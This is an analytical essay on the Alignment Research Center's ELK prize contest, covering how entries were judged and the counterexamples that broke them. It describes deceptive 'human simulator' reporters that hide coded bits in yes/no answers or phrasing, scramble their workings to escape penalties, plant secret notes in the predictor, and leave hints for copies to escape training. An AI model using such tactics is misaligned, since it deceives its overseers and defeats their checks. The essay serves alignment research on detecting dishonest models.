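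The reporter can also hide information in the answers themselves. It knows the answers to many questions that people are unsure about, so it can use "yes" and "no" as code without anyone catching it. This code may transmit more information than truthful answers would. If the true answer to each of twenty such questions is "yes" nine times out of ten, truthful answers carry about 0.47 bits each, or at most 9.4 bits in total, whereas a code that uses "yes" and "no" equally often carries 20 bits.

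None of the nine features listed by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) mentions phrasing, so on a literal reading this counterexample was new. ARC still gave only an honourable mention to proposals that it could break this way. It reasoned that such channels are "essentially always available", so the breaker had assumed nothing substantive beyond what was already on the list.

Some entrants had closed these channels. They stripped out everything in an answer except its meaning, or asked only questions with few possible answers. They also required the answers to be consistent with each other, so the reporter could not choose each one independently. If it answered that the vault was dark all night, it could not also answer that a guard stood there reading. The reporter could then hide a message only in its choice of a whole possible world, which had to be coherent and believable to a person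 who had seen the footage.

ARC did not know whether a reporter could do this with a realistic amount of computation. To break these entries, it had to imagine a world where the reporter could because some details are free to vary. Events on the dark side of the moon, for example, don't affect the answers to most other questions, so a reporter could give any answer about them without contradicting itself.

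The builder can avoid asking about the moon. But wherever tampering is possible, the footage leaves many questions unanswered, including whether tampering has happened. The reporter could then use the answer to the owner's most important question as one more bit of code.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) called this "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world" and awarded prizes. Many of the prizes depended on that judgement, since ARC's list of winners has sixteen people or teams in this category and thirteen in the other five combined.

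### How much worse does the world have to be?

ARC seems to have judged whether a counterexample was new by how much more pessimistic the breaker had to become. It applied the same standard to entries that compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. For those entries, the breaker had to assume a way of approximating the best compression with little computation. ARC called this "an additional further pessimistic assumption" and paid prizes for those entries too.

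A breaker supplies a test case and a bad reporter. ARC's rule required something new in the test case, so an entry did not qualify just because ARC had to think of a new bad reporter to defeat it. For example, the reporter that uses a random seed and the reporter that hides bits in its phrasing were different, but both work in worlds that entrants already had to handle.

As before, L is the set of situations the breaker can build from the published features, and F(s) is the set where strategy s fails. Nearly every situation in L includes a language that can express an answer in more than one way. So if hidden phrasing can defeat a strategy, that strategy fails inside L, even though ARC had never written about phrasing in those situations.

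Free details are harder to classify. The nine features neither provide them nor rule them out, so someone has to decide which unmentioned facts about a world the breaker may assume. ARC let the breaker assume flexible phrasing but not free details that are easy to exploit.

That seems a reasonable place to draw the line. The listed features let the breaker make translation require as much computation as they like, which covers any trick that needs a fixed amount. They less obviously cover a trick whose computation grows with the size of the message. If consistency rules tie together 100 yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, more than 10³⁰, and a reporter that had to search them for a believable set that carried its message would never finish. Free details let the reporter skip this search, but the breaker has to assume them separately.

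Participants sometimes argued in the same terms. In the comments on the contest announcement, one of them wrote that it did not take "super-exotically pessimistic assumptions" to find a problem with the proposal to train a reporter against a series of increasingly strong evaluators.

### The obfuscated human simulator

Another group of entries proposed recognising a human simulator by how easily it could be converted into a good predictor of human behaviour. This should be fairly easy for a human simulator, which contains a model of how people think, and harder for a direct translator.

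One version trained a second model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's activations. Another measured how much the reporter would have to change to predict people well, and a third looked for structural similarities between the reporter and a model known to predict people. All of them needed a way to distinguish predicting people from reporting honestly, since an honest reporter also gives people's answers on the training questions. The builder could do this by using questions that people are uncertain about, which the training set leaves out, or by asking how uncertain people would say they were.

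The counterexample is a human simulator with scrambled workings. It still answers as a person would, but a second model gains nothing by looking inside, because unscrambling it can be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) took its extreme case from cryptography, where researchers widely thought "indistinguishability obfuscation" was possible. In ARC's account, such a method would scramble the reporter so thoroughly that nobody could do anything with it except run it. Much simpler scrambling would have been enough against each of the actual proposals.

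Scrambling may slow the simulator down, but the breaker can describe a predictor whose translation is slower still. If the plain simulator takes a million steps and scrambling makes it a thousand times slower, the scrambled simulator takes a billion steps. The breaker can then describe a predictor whose translation takes a trillion, which is a thousand times more. ARC gave these proposals honourable mentions. It did not explain why, but the breaker needed only the difference in computation time that was already on the list.

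The same scrambling defeated two entries that tried to repair an older idea. Christiano and colleagues had suggested penalising a reporter that gives consistent answers when paired with many different predictors, since a human simulator hardly depends on which predictor it has. Their counterexample was a reporter that checks whether it has the expected predictor and, if not, gives inconsistent answers. The two entries also penalised reporters that are easy to modify to work with many predictors. A scrambled version of the counterexample reporter is hard to modify in this way, so it escapes the penalty.

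One entrant who won nothing described a similar idea in the comments on the Alignment Research Center announcement. The entrant would first train a deliberate human simulator, penalising it for telling the truth about a missing diamond when a believable lie was available. Training would then penalise the real reporter for using about as much computation as the simulator, or for looking at similar parts of the predictor. The entrant had also supplied a counterexample, in which the reporter avoids the penalty by wasting some computation and looking at a few random parts of the predictor.

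The entrant could only guess why this had not won. Perhaps the counterexample was too obvious, someone had already thought of it, or it was too similar to the one about pretending not to work with other predictors. The last guess is plausible by ARC's standard, since in both cases a bad reporter can easily disguise itself. But the entrant, who had worked through the problem carefully enough to find a counterexample to their own proposal, still could not tell whether it counted as new.

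### Old counterexamples in new places

ARC also had trouble deciding when a counterexample was new. Some entries penalised the reporter for using too many of the predictor's variables, and let it choose which ones to look at for each question. In the closest listed counterexample, a model can predict what people will believe *before* it determines what is true. Against these entries, the breaker needed a model that can predict what people will believe from *fewer variables* than it needs to determine what is true.

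The Alignment Research Center wrote that these counterexamples were "not technically the same counterexample, although they have identical structure". It considered it a little ambiguous whether entries defeated this way should win. It usually did not have to decide, because most of these entries had other ingredients that took a more complicated counterexample to break.

Someone who read the list strictly could have paid them, since no listed feature compares how many variables the two tasks need. Someone who asked how much worse the world had become would probably have refused. A world where human belief takes fewer variables to predict doesn't seem much worse than one where it takes less time. The listed features also already make the translator need more and more variables as the predictor's net grows.

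Two counterexamples to the same proposal can also be different. One commenter considered the penalty on "downstream" variables, such as the forecast footage, and supposed that the predictor has one variable for whether the diamond is missing at each moment and another for whether it was ever missing. If a missing diamond is never returned in the training examples, any diamond that was ever missing is still missing at the last moment. A reporter that checks only that moment therefore gets a perfect score in training, but it gives the wrong answer when a thief takes the diamond and brings it back.

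According to the reply in the Alignment Research Center thread, the commenter's counterexample was valid but of "a different flavor" from the published one. In the published counterexample, the reporter benefits from knowing what people will believe, while in the commenter's it relies on a pattern that happens to hold throughout the training data. The difference is real, but "flavor" was about the most exact term used for it.

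A longer exchange in the same thread was about how broadly an old counterexample applied. The proposal was to penalise answers that show strange correlations. Suppose people think a plan gives the SmartVault a 30 per cent chance of saving the diamond and an independent 30 per cent chance of tampering with the camera. The diamond looks safe if either happens, so they expect it to look safe 51 per cent of the time.

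The predictor, however, foresees that the diamond will always look safe. A human simulator has to explain this as a person would. It gives tampering and a real rescue each a probability of about 59 per cent, and both together about 18 per cent. If the two were independent, they would occur together 35 per cent of the time. Over many plans, its answers would therefore show tampering and real rescues occurring together suspiciously rarely.

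The published counterexample was a reporter that uses an intermediate model, somewhat better than the human one, to find and smooth out these correlations. A commenter asked why a model twice the size of the human's should remove most of the discrepancies with a predictor a trillion times the size. The answer was that most discrepancies are too small to look suspicious, and the large ones are likely to be where even a slightly better model disagrees most with people.

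The commenter then asked about an improved check that would always favour the direct translator. The person who replied wrote that it "wouldn't be clear" that the counterexample could be extended to cover this check, but suspected that it could. Extending it might take more concrete detail about how the reporter beats the check. If someone had entered the improved check in the contest, those details could have decided whether it won.

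### The counterexamples ARC set aside

ARC's worst case left out models that escape the training set-up, such as the one that leaves hints for its copies. The participant who raised this thought the problem was much wider than consistency checks, since any proposal that keeps training an AI after it becomes superintelligent has to prevent it from working out how to escape.

The participant also wanted builders and breakers to work under the same assumptions. If a builder may assume that the AI is not clever enough to escape, the same limit should presumably apply to a breaker who defeats another strategy by assuming that the AI can outwit the smartest human. That would make several rejected strategies look better.

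The reply, written on ARC's behalf in the Alignment Research Center thread, gave some technical reasons for hope. Training could reward the model for the probability it assigns to its answers being consistent with the copies' answers, rather than for its actual score, so that hints would raise its reward less. If the model is actively searching for ways to escape, developers could try applying ELK earlier, to whatever part of the model evaluates possible lines of thought. Otherwise, the only opponent is the training process, which is a fairly weak one. With efficient enough homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, developers might even be able to hide each training example from the reporter's surroundings and defeat any opponent.

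None of this removes the counterexample, and ARC did not claim in its reply that it does. ARC called the choice of which counterexamples to tackle first "a complicated aesthetic judgment". It also admitted that it was not obvious how to define the problem narrowly enough to exclude this counterexample without also excluding other difficulties it cared about, though it was willing to bet that it could.

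Setting aside counterexamples that defeat every proposal is a sensible way to choose a research problem, since they don't help in choosing between proposals. It was awkward as a contest rule. In the announcement, ARC advised entrants not to worry about a predictor that had already learned some complicated kind of optimisation, but to worry about optimisation that their own training scheme might encourage. A consistency check that rewards copies for agreeing could encourage such optimisation. Someone who read the announcement but not the comments might have discarded an idea that ARC would have paid $50,000 for.

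### How objective was it?

ARC's rule was objective in the easy cases, in the sense that two careful people would apply it the same way without consulting each other. Anyone who accepts the listed gap in cost can check that the randomised reporter benefits from it. Most people would probably also agree, once it was pointed out, that a reporter can nearly always vary its phrasing. But pessimism has no standard measure, and ARC never defined "substantive", so two people could agree on every step of the argument about free details and still disagree about whether ARC should pay.

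Even a sharper definition would leave another difficulty. An entry was supposed to win if it failed nowhere in L, but ARC could establish only that it had not found a failure there. If someone discovered an easy way to hide messages in consistent answers without relying on convenient free details, many of the sixteen winners in that category would turn out to have failed in a listed world all along. So whether a counterexample had to be new depended partly on how inventive ARC was, since it acted as breaker as well as judge.

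Even when ARC said an idea was already covered, the reason could be hard to follow. The participant whose two rough ideas ARC had turned down described the second as a "mini-model". The AI would have to build a small model, less intelligent than its human supervisor, that could do the same predicting and reporting. A direct translator would only need to compress what it already had, whereas a human simulator would have to fit an imitation of a larger mind into a smaller one. The participant suspected that the simulator's task might not be so hard, and reported that ARC considered the idea covered. Someone else in the thread gave the listed counterexample for the first idea but was not sure why ARC had rejected the second.

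The Alignment Research Center (ARC) described its decisions as "fuzzy judgment calls", expected that it had made plenty of mistakes, and had no time to correct them. It also acknowledged that its standards were uneven between the two halves of the contest. In the first round ARC paid 8 people from 30 distinct proposals, about 27 per cent, while over the whole contest it gave 32 prizes for 197 proposals, about 16 per cent. The lower overall rate could reflect a stricter standard later in the contest, but it could also reflect weaker late entries or a longer list of counterexamples to get past.

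## How were the other prize-winning ideas broken?

More than half of the winning proposals rewarded the reporter for being useful to a second AI. The rest relied on other differences between the direct translator and the human simulator, such as how abruptly their answers change or how much of the predictor they need to read. ARC found counterexamples to these proposals too, but some of the counterexamples are much stronger than others.

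### The screen that goes up between frames

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists Sam Marks as the only winner for the idea that a reporter's answers should be continuous, meaning that a small change in the world should change them only slightly. ARC paid Marks $20,000 in the first round.

In the example, a robber steals the diamond while putting up a screen that plays footage of the diamond in the room. A camera will catch a slow screen, but if the screen goes up entirely between two frames, nobody watching can tell. Imagine ten attempts, each twice as fast as the one before, and a camera that takes 400 frames a second, or one every 2.5 milliseconds:

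| Attempt | Time the screen takes to go up | Does the camera catch it? | Direct translator: "Is the diamond in the room?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond in the room?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | 0.5 seconds | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | 0.25 seconds | Yes | No | No |
| 4 to 8 | 125 down to 7.8 milliseconds | Yes | No | No |
| 9 | 3.9 milliseconds | Yes | No | No |
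| 10 | 2.0 milliseconds | No | No | Yes |

The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, and the translator gives the same answer for both. The simulator changes its answer because the footage suddenly looks normal. It works backwards from what the camera shows to what probably happened, and a smooth process can have jumps when run backwards. For example, a clock's minute hand moves smoothly, but the minutes it shows jump from just under 60 to 0 as it passes the twelve.

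The builder can turn this into a penalty. Let z be the predictor's internal state and r(z) the reporter's answer, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For each chosen pair of nearby states z and z′, training adds |r(z) − r(z′)| to the loss. If consecutive attempts produce nearby states, the ten attempts make nine pairs. The penalties over these pairs add up to 0 for the translator and 1 for the simulator, whose answer changes between attempts nine and ten. The penalty needs no human labels, so the builder can apply it to the tenth attempt even though people would label that one wrongly. ARC suggested using questions whose answers people expect to vary smoothly, such as where objects are and which way they face.

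The breaker's counterexample is a predictor that represents the world as a set of sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes the text but can completely change the situation it describes. Suppose one state contains "the diamond is in the room" and its neighbour contains "the diamond is not in the room", while the forecast footage shows a diamond in both. The translator correctly changes its answer and receives a penalty of 1, while the simulator answers "yes" both times and receives none. If training includes twenty such pairs along with the ten robberies, the translator's total penalty is 20 and the simulator's is 1, so the penalty now favours the simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

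The builder could require the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, for example by making the forecast footage change gradually with the internal state, or the state change gradually over time. ARC doubted that such a representation always exists. It also pointed out that the world can change abruptly. A small change in a ball's momentum can determine whether it gets over a ridge, which makes a large difference to where it is a few seconds later. Requiring smoothness in such cases would penalise an accurate model.

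The counterexample clearly defeats the penalty as described. A predictor that stores sentences is easy to imagine. It was also a new assumption, because none of ARC's published features specifies whether similar internal states represent similar situations. The case against continuity in general is weaker, because it depends on ARC not having seen or found a definition under which the translator is smoother than the simulator.

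Christiano and colleagues also cite an older proposal by Taylor and colleagues to learn a distance between possible worlds, under which worlds change slowly over time and nearby worlds respond similarly to every input. If tampering has connected the camera and actuators to a perfect simulation of an untouched vault, the tampered vault responds to every input exactly as an untouched one would, so the second condition gives no reason to place the two far apart.

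### Letting the reporter see less

The simulator needs the forecast footage, but the translator doesn't. Six people on ARC's list of winners tried to exploit this difference by limiting what the reporter reads.

Some entries penalised the reporter for each variable it used. Others trained a "reconstructor", a second model that tries to predict the footage from the same variables the reporter sees, and penalised the reporter if the reconstructor succeeded. A builder could also make the reporter do much of its computation after seeing only a small part of the predictor, or show it a random part and hope that some of the resulting reporters are honest. ARC's counterexamples depended on who chooses the variables.

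If the reporter chooses which variables to read, it can pick the ones that reveal what people will believe. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. A reporter that reads the variable for the rigged camera can already predict that people will think the diamond is safe. To determine whether it is safe, the reporter would also have to read the variable for whether the robber took it. Penalizing the reporter for each variable it reads therefore encourages it to stop too early. The reconstructor does not solve this, because the variables that reveal people's beliefs may sometimes reveal less about the footage than the variables that reveal the truth.

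If the builder chooses the variables, each question gets its own small, fixed set. This would work well in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change according to a few simple rules. A "glider" is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid. To tell whether a glider is in a certain place at a certain time, a reporter needs to read only the cells there at that time.

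The breaker replies with a predictor that keeps a list of claims in an internal language. Where it stores the claim about the diamond may depend on what else it detected and in what order, so no fixed set of variables reliably contains the answer. This counterexample seems very strong because the honest reporter fails even when it doesn't have to compete with the simulator. To fix this, the builder has to let the reporter choose which variables to read, which brings back the rigged camera problem.

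If the builder chooses the variables at random, the hope is that some sets will be enough for translation but not for simulation. The breaker assumes that simulation needs far fewer variables. Suppose the translator needs a million particular variables, the simulator needs a hundred others, and the builder drops each variable independently with the same probability. For even one set in a thousand to contain everything the translator needs, the builder can drop only about seven variables in every million. Only about seven in 10,000 of those sets would lack any of the simulator's hundred variables, so almost every set that permits translation also permits simulation.

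The builder could drop variables in cleverer patterns, such as removing related ones together. ARC thought this might help somewhat but expected the same counterexample to work. The calculation above assumes each variable is dropped independently, so it can't confirm that expectation.

### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant known only as "P", proposed putting a compressor between the predictor and the reporter. The compressor turns the predictor's state into a much shorter message Z, and the reporter must be able to answer a large set of questions S from Z. Training either makes Z as short as possible or penalises the compressor when another AI can reconstruct the footage from Z. They hoped Z would contain enough information for an honest answer but too little to work out what a person would believe.

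The counterexample is a compressor that itself simulates the person. It works out how likely the person would think each possible combination of answers to S is, and writes the result in the most efficient code.

Suppose S contains three yes-or-no questions: whether the diamond is on its pedestal, whether the door is locked and whether anybody is in the room. Writing out the three answers takes three bits. An ideal code uses log₂(1/p) bits for a message of probability p, so a combination of answers that people think is 90 per cent likely takes only about 0.15 bits on average. To help with direct translation, a message would have to contain parts of the predictor's state that mean nothing to a person. The dishonest compressor can leave those parts out, and its message reveals nothing about the footage beyond what follows from the answers.

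But the compressor has to find those probabilities. The simplest way is to go through every possible world and check what a person would answer in it. If worlds can differ in just 300 yes-or-no respects, there are 2³⁰⁰ of them, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The Alignment Research Center admitted that it was unclear whether the counterexample was computationally feasible, and that compression "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder".

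No physical computer could finish such a search, so the breaker needs a shortcut that comes close to the ideal code with a reasonable amount of computation. ARC wrote that such shortcuts exist in some settings, but did not describe a predictor and a person for whom one would work. Approximate inference was enough for an ordinary human simulator, which only had to match the labels. Here the approximation also has to compress better than direct translation.

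The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not object to strange counterexamples. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains that a pathological case may interest only theorists, but that even exotic counterexamples are very valuable in a search for worst-case solutions. That is a good reason to accept an unlikely world that somebody has described, but not one whose description is still missing an essential part.

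This counterexample is the weakest of the group as a reason to abandon compression. ARC expected that in practice the best compressor would use something like direct translation in some places and something more like imitation in others, but the owner would still be unsure which answers to trust.

### Changing one answer and watching the others

Abram Demski's proposal tests the reporter by intervening on the predictor. Intervening on a variable means setting its value by hand, which changes its effects but not its causes. If somebody sets off the vault's alarm by hand, guards will come, but no burglar will appear. Someone who only observes the alarm ringing would reasonably suspect a burglar. A simulator that infers everything from footage is likely to confuse intervening with observing.

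In the version that the Alignment Research Center describes, a round of training goes like this:

1. A person questions the reporter about some situation.
2. The person, or a random process, picks a question Q and a different answer A, for example "what if the alarm had been ringing?"
3. Training makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that leads the reporter to answer A.
4. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on what changed.
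5. The reporter answers a range of questions about the new state, and the person judges whether the answers are plausible.

Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) explains the origin of the idea. Demski first considered looking for parts of the predictor that behave like the things they represent. In a computer model of a hurricane, for example, changing the air pressure in one place has effects that spread much as they would in a real hurricane. But a predictor can also reason from effects to causes, as when it infers earlier events from a new observation. Its computation then runs in a different order from the events, so the match disappears. Demski therefore asked the reporter what would change, instead of looking for the answer in the predictor's structure. The reporter does not learn which intervention has taken place and has to answer each question separately by examining the predictor.

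This rules out an ordinary human simulator, but Demski also gave the counterexample. A bad reporter can reserve one part of the predictor for notes. When a person asks about a ringing alarm, the change writes "the alarm is ringing" there in code. The reporter later reads the note and gives the answer a person would give after seeing the original footage and being told about the alarm.

ARC calls the reserved part a "signal". If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person as usual. If the signal has been altered, the reporter decodes the alteration. Searching for the smallest change helps the bad reporter, because naming one of a thousand possible interventions takes only ten bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024), whereas a believable change to how the predictor represents the alarm might affect thousands of variables. Training would therefore favor altering the signal, and the resulting answers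 would pass the person's checks.

ARC also raised the more basic objection that it is hard to make the right change when an answer does not depend on a fixed set of variables. The predictor that keeps an unpredictable list of claims is a problem here too.

The counterexample with the notes is convincing because it specifies what the reporter reads and writes, and why training would prefer that reporter. It applies most directly to the rule of making the smallest change, though ARC did not think other ways of defining an intervention would work either. Demski saw a possible repair. The bad reporter looks suspicious because it always reads the same place, whatever the question, and a builder could penalise that. The breaker would then need a reporter that stores its notes in different places.

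### Growing the reporter along with the predictor

Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and the team of Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas proposed training a series of increasingly strong predictors, M₁ to M_N, each with its own reporter, R₁ to R_N. Training penalises the complexity of each change from one reporter to the next, rather than the complexity of the last reporter.

Suppose the translator for predictor M_k takes k thousand lines of code, and the human simulator always takes 50 thousand. A penalty on total length favours the simulator from the 51st predictor onwards. Under a penalty on changes, updating the translator counts as only one thousand lines, while replacing it with a simulator counts as far more. Translation is the simplest method at the start, so the reporters begin honest, and the penalty on changes would always favour keeping them honest. ARC notes that many machine learning researchers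 similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest, because preserving honesty takes only small updates.

The breaker replies that a predictor can gradually adopt a new way of thinking. In the Game of Life, one predictor might track individual cells and another might track gliders, with no obvious method in between. A predictor that tracks cells could start giving the glider method a weight w, so that its forecast is (1 − w) times the old one plus w times the new one. When w rises from 0 to 0.01, the forecasts barely change, but the translator immediately needs a complete second dictionary. If that takes 80 thousand lines and a simulator takes 50 thousand, the update that adds the least code is a simulator for the new method. The reporter then answers honestly about whatever the predictor represents in the old way and imitates human answers about the rest.

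The builder can argue that a good predictor would need its own way to convert between methods. For example, it might follow most of the grid as gliders but switch to cells in a region where the details matter. The translator could use this conversion to learn the new method gradually. ARC answered that it already assumed translation is more complex than either method. It found it easy to also assume that the predictor would gain more by improving the new method than by learning to convert, until the new method replaced the old one.

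The basic counterexample is plausible, since a predictor's forecasts can change gradually even if the way it makes them changes suddenly. The answer to the builder's reply is less certain because it depends on a predictor that uses two methods for a while but gains little from connecting them, and ARC gave no worked example of one.

### Borrowing the human model

ARC discusses one more strategy among the prize-winning ideas, although its list of winners has no category for it. In this strategy, the predictor hands part of its work to another AI that reasons with the human model of the world, possibly much better than any human could. The reporter translates the predictor's state into human terms, the other AI draws conclusions from that translation, and the reporter translates the conclusions back for the predictor.

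The hope is that an honest reporter would save the predictor work by describing the real situation, so that the other AI can do some of the human reasoning. If the reporter imitates a person instead, the predictor gets nothing useful back, because the imitation already required all of that reasoning.

But the reporter can get even more help by inventing a situation. Suppose the predictor needs the result of a long calculation. The reporter describes a room with a computer running that calculation, and makes everything that happens next depend on the output. The other AI then has to do the calculation to work out what happens next. If the other AI can run a billion steps, and a fifth of them would be useful to the predictor when the description is honest, then an honest description saves the predictor 200 million steps. Describing the invented computer could save the predictor nearly a billion,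 even though the description has almost nothing to do with the real room.

This shows that rewarding useful descriptions is not the same as rewarding true ones, but it may not defeat a complete training scheme. People can see whether an ordinary room has a computer in the corner, so training on the labelled questions would penalise the most obvious inventions. The breaker would have to describe a reporter that invents computers only where people cannot check, and show that this still saves more work than honesty does.

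### One assumption behind most of the breaks

Most of these counterexamples depend on human simulation being less demanding than direct translation in some sense. The simulator needs fewer variables, needs less code when the predictor adopts a new method, or can compress the predictor's state with a reasonable amount of resources. The reporter that reads notes also has to simulate a person, so a penalty on computation would eliminate it if translation took less computation. The Alignment Research Center had already built this difference into its nine listed features.

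ARC used it against weaker entries too. Some of these hid random parts of the input, so that a simulator would have to work out what the labeller had seen. ARC answered that if simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, a simulator that makes its best guess about the missing parts can also be simpler and faster than a translator.

Continuity and fixed sets of variables are exceptions. They fail because of how the predictor stores information, and would still fail if simulating a person took a lot of compute. The invented computer also doesn't depend on simulation taking little compute.

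The other verdicts all rely on the same assumption, so they should not count as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose somebody is 80 per cent sure that the necessary gap in complexity or computation is possible, and has no other doubts about five of the counterexamples. Then there is an 80 per cent chance that all five work and a 20 per cent chance that none do. If each relied on its own independent assumption, also 80 per cent likely, the chance that all five work would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If the gap is impossible, the builder might not need any of these proposals, because a simple penalty on complexity or computation could be enough to select the translator.

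Christiano and colleagues give their most precise argument for the gap in an appendix about the Game of Life. They imagine people who live in that world and see only how many cells are alive in each large block. These people know how gliders and other objects behave, but not which cells make them up. A translator has to store the full pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human model only has to describe how the objects behave, and Christiano and colleagues expect this description to grow more slowly.

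Suppose an object has n cells, the translator needs n lines of code and the simulator needs 1,000√n. The two are equally long at a million cells. At 100 million cells, the translator needs 100 million lines and the simulator needs only 10 million. Christiano and colleagues argue that computation time could behave similarly, because the translator has to check every cell while people see only a coarser picture. This makes the gap plausible, but the gap depends on those growth rates. A builder could object that a very large pattern may be regular enough to have a short description.

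Simulation could also take even less computation than this, because a predictor that forecasts a world with people in it probably already contains a good model of them, which the reporter could reuse. Christiano and colleagues leave this out of their main counterexamples because a reporter that models people on its own is a simpler and more general threat.

The assumption is less secure when the people being imitated have a lot of help from AI. ARC's human simulator is supposed to imitate people who use AI to train better AI assistants, which then help them train even better ones, and so on. ARC conceded that imitating the end result of this process might be too slow or too complex, or that the imitation might give the right answer to every question. A builder would need a new argument to use either possibility. A builder who argued that the imitation is too complex would also have to ensure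 that a reporter could not match the training data without that complexity.

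## How did the rule cope with 197 entries?

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and had only two researchers to look for counterexamples to them. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About 16 per cent of the proposals won a prize, and 28 per cent won either a prize or an honourable mention.

### What ARC paid

The honourable mentions cost $24,000, leaving $250,000 for the 32 prizes, an average of about $7,800. Most prizes were probably small. Every first-round award was a multiple of $5,000, and if ARC kept to that, at least half of the 32 prizes were for the $5,000 minimum. Thirty-two minimum prizes would cost $160,000, leaving $90,000, or 18 increments of $5,000. Sam Marks's $20,000 prize used three of those increments, so at most 15 other winners can have received more than $5,000.

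The first round covered entries submitted before 14 January. ARC evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. The final total almost certainly includes this money, although ARC never stated so directly. It gave the total for the whole contest, and five of the first-round winners appear again in the final list. On that assumption, the prize money divides like this:

| | First round | After the first round | Whole contest |
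|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 30 | 167 | 197 |
| Prize money, without honourable mentions | $70,000 | $180,000 | $250,000 |
| Prize money per proposal | $2,333 | $1,078 | $1,269 |

The average fell by more than half after the first round. Comparing averages is safer than comparing the number of winners, because one first-round award covered more than one proposal and another went to two people jointly. But ARC counted "distinct" proposals in the first round, and if it counted similar proposals separately later, that alone would lower the average.

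The final list of winners does not exactly match what ARC paid. It includes Holden Karnofsky twice, although ARC could not pay him because he was a board member, and it omits Scott Viteri, who won $10,000 in the first round. If the total includes the $15,000 that Karnofsky would have received, ARC paid out $259,000. The $11,000 in retroactive prizes was probably additional, since two of those prizes, of $3,000 and $2,000, match neither kind of award in the final count.

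### Who judged the entries, and how quickly

Around 21 January, someone replying on ARC's behalf in the Alignment Research Center thread wrote that more entries had arrived than expected and that "Mark [Xu] has been handling all the reviews". They gave this as a reason to keep the contest open for another 20 days. The reply covers only the first few weeks, so Paul Christiano may have helped with later entries.

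ARC had published the first-round results by 26 January, less than two weeks after the cut-off. The final deadline was 15 February, but in practice ARC accepted entries until somebody there checked their email at about 10 a.m. Pacific time the next day. The final results appeared three weeks later, around 9 March. ARC therefore judged 167 proposals in the 54 days after the first cut-off, or about three a day.

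A research proposal can take hours to understand, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) could keep up with 197 entries because so many entrants had the same ideas. ARC admitted that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge, and found that most explored approaches its researchers had already considered. Its results described 17 approaches that together covered about 90 per cent of the entries, or roughly ten entries per approach.

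### Many entries, few ideas

ARC's work can be split into two parts. Someone had to read each entry and decide which idea it contained, and someone had to find a counterexample to each distinct idea. If there are n entries and k distinct ideas, and these tasks take s and c hours each, the total time is

T = sn + ck.

ARC did not publish how long any of the work took, so the hours in this example are invented. It assumes that reading and sorting an entry takes half an hour and finding a counterexample to a new idea takes eight hours. Counting each of the 17 approaches as one idea, and each of the remaining 20 or so entries as another, gives about 37 ideas. Sorting all 197 entries would then take about 99 hours and finding counterexamples about 296, for a total of about 395. If every entry had contained a different idea, the total would have been about 1,675 hours.

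ARC had also done some of the second part before the contest began, because it already knew counterexamples to many of these ideas. When an idea was new, ARC spent the eight hours on research it wanted to do anyway.

A single counterexample answered a whole group of entries. Like the participant whose evaluators ran from H1 to H100, these entrants wanted to train a reporter on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators, H(1) to H(N), and hoped that it would extrapolate to the truth. ARC replied that the reporter might instead learn to imitate some later evaluator, H(M), who is more careful than any in the training data but still misses some kinds of tampering. Some entrants arranged their evaluators in a lattice instead of a line, but the same counterexample applied, so those entries took only the time needed to sort them.

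A small change to the idea would need a different counterexample, though. If the builder labels each judgment with the number of the evaluator who made it, a reporter that always imitates H(M) can do badly in training because it does not reproduce the earlier evaluators' mistakes. ARC raised this possibility itself. Its counterexample was a reporter that learns how the training labels depend on the evaluator's number and behaves badly when given a number the training process could never have produced.

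So sorting the entries required close reading. A few lines on how to stop the reporter from hiding messages in its phrasing could decide whether an entry won a prize or an honourable mention. Entries that limited what the reporter could read often combined several methods. A tired reader who recognised the general idea and moved on could miss the detail that made an entry eligible.

### What suffered

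ARC admitted to fuzzy judgments and slightly inconsistent standards, which fits this account. If Xu made most of the decisions, nobody had to reconcile different judges' standards, but one person's standard can still drift over two months, particularly as the list of known counterexamples grows.

ARC had no time to correct its mistakes. Rereading the roughly 140 proposals that won nothing would have taken another 70 hours, at half an hour each. But a second researcher could have judged 20 random entries without knowing the first decision, which would have taken about ten hours, plus some time for unfamiliar ideas. Disagreement on one entry would have been reassuring, but disagreement on six would have shown that many of ARC's borderline decisions were close to arbitrary. ARC published no such comparison.

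Outsiders could not make the comparison either, because ARC did not publish all the entries. It encouraged entrants to post their own, and some did, but those entries are unlikely to be a representative sample. Readers of the published results can therefore assess ARC's counterexamples to each general approach, but not whether ARC applied them correctly to particular entries.

The Alignment Research Center warned that failing to win a prize "isn't a consistent signal about the value of a proposal". The warning was fair to the entrants, but it meant they learned little from the result. The entrant who had proposed penalising the reporter for resembling a deliberate human simulator was told only that the proposal had not won. The entrant then posted it in the comments in case it gave somebody else an idea. A reply in the center's thread thanked the entrant but did not explain the decision.

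Some participants got more from the discussion than from the judging. One newcomer, who had heard about the contest from a YouTube channel and had no background in the field, expected the proposal to "end in the trash" and worried about having wasted people's time. The newcomer then argued that no training method could guarantee a correct reporter, because the parts of the predictor's internal state are all correlated. Another commenter replied that information can disappear between steps of a computation, so the parts may still be distinguishable. Over several exchanges, the newcomer revised the argument and reached a point from ARC's announcement, that better data alone would probably not be enough.

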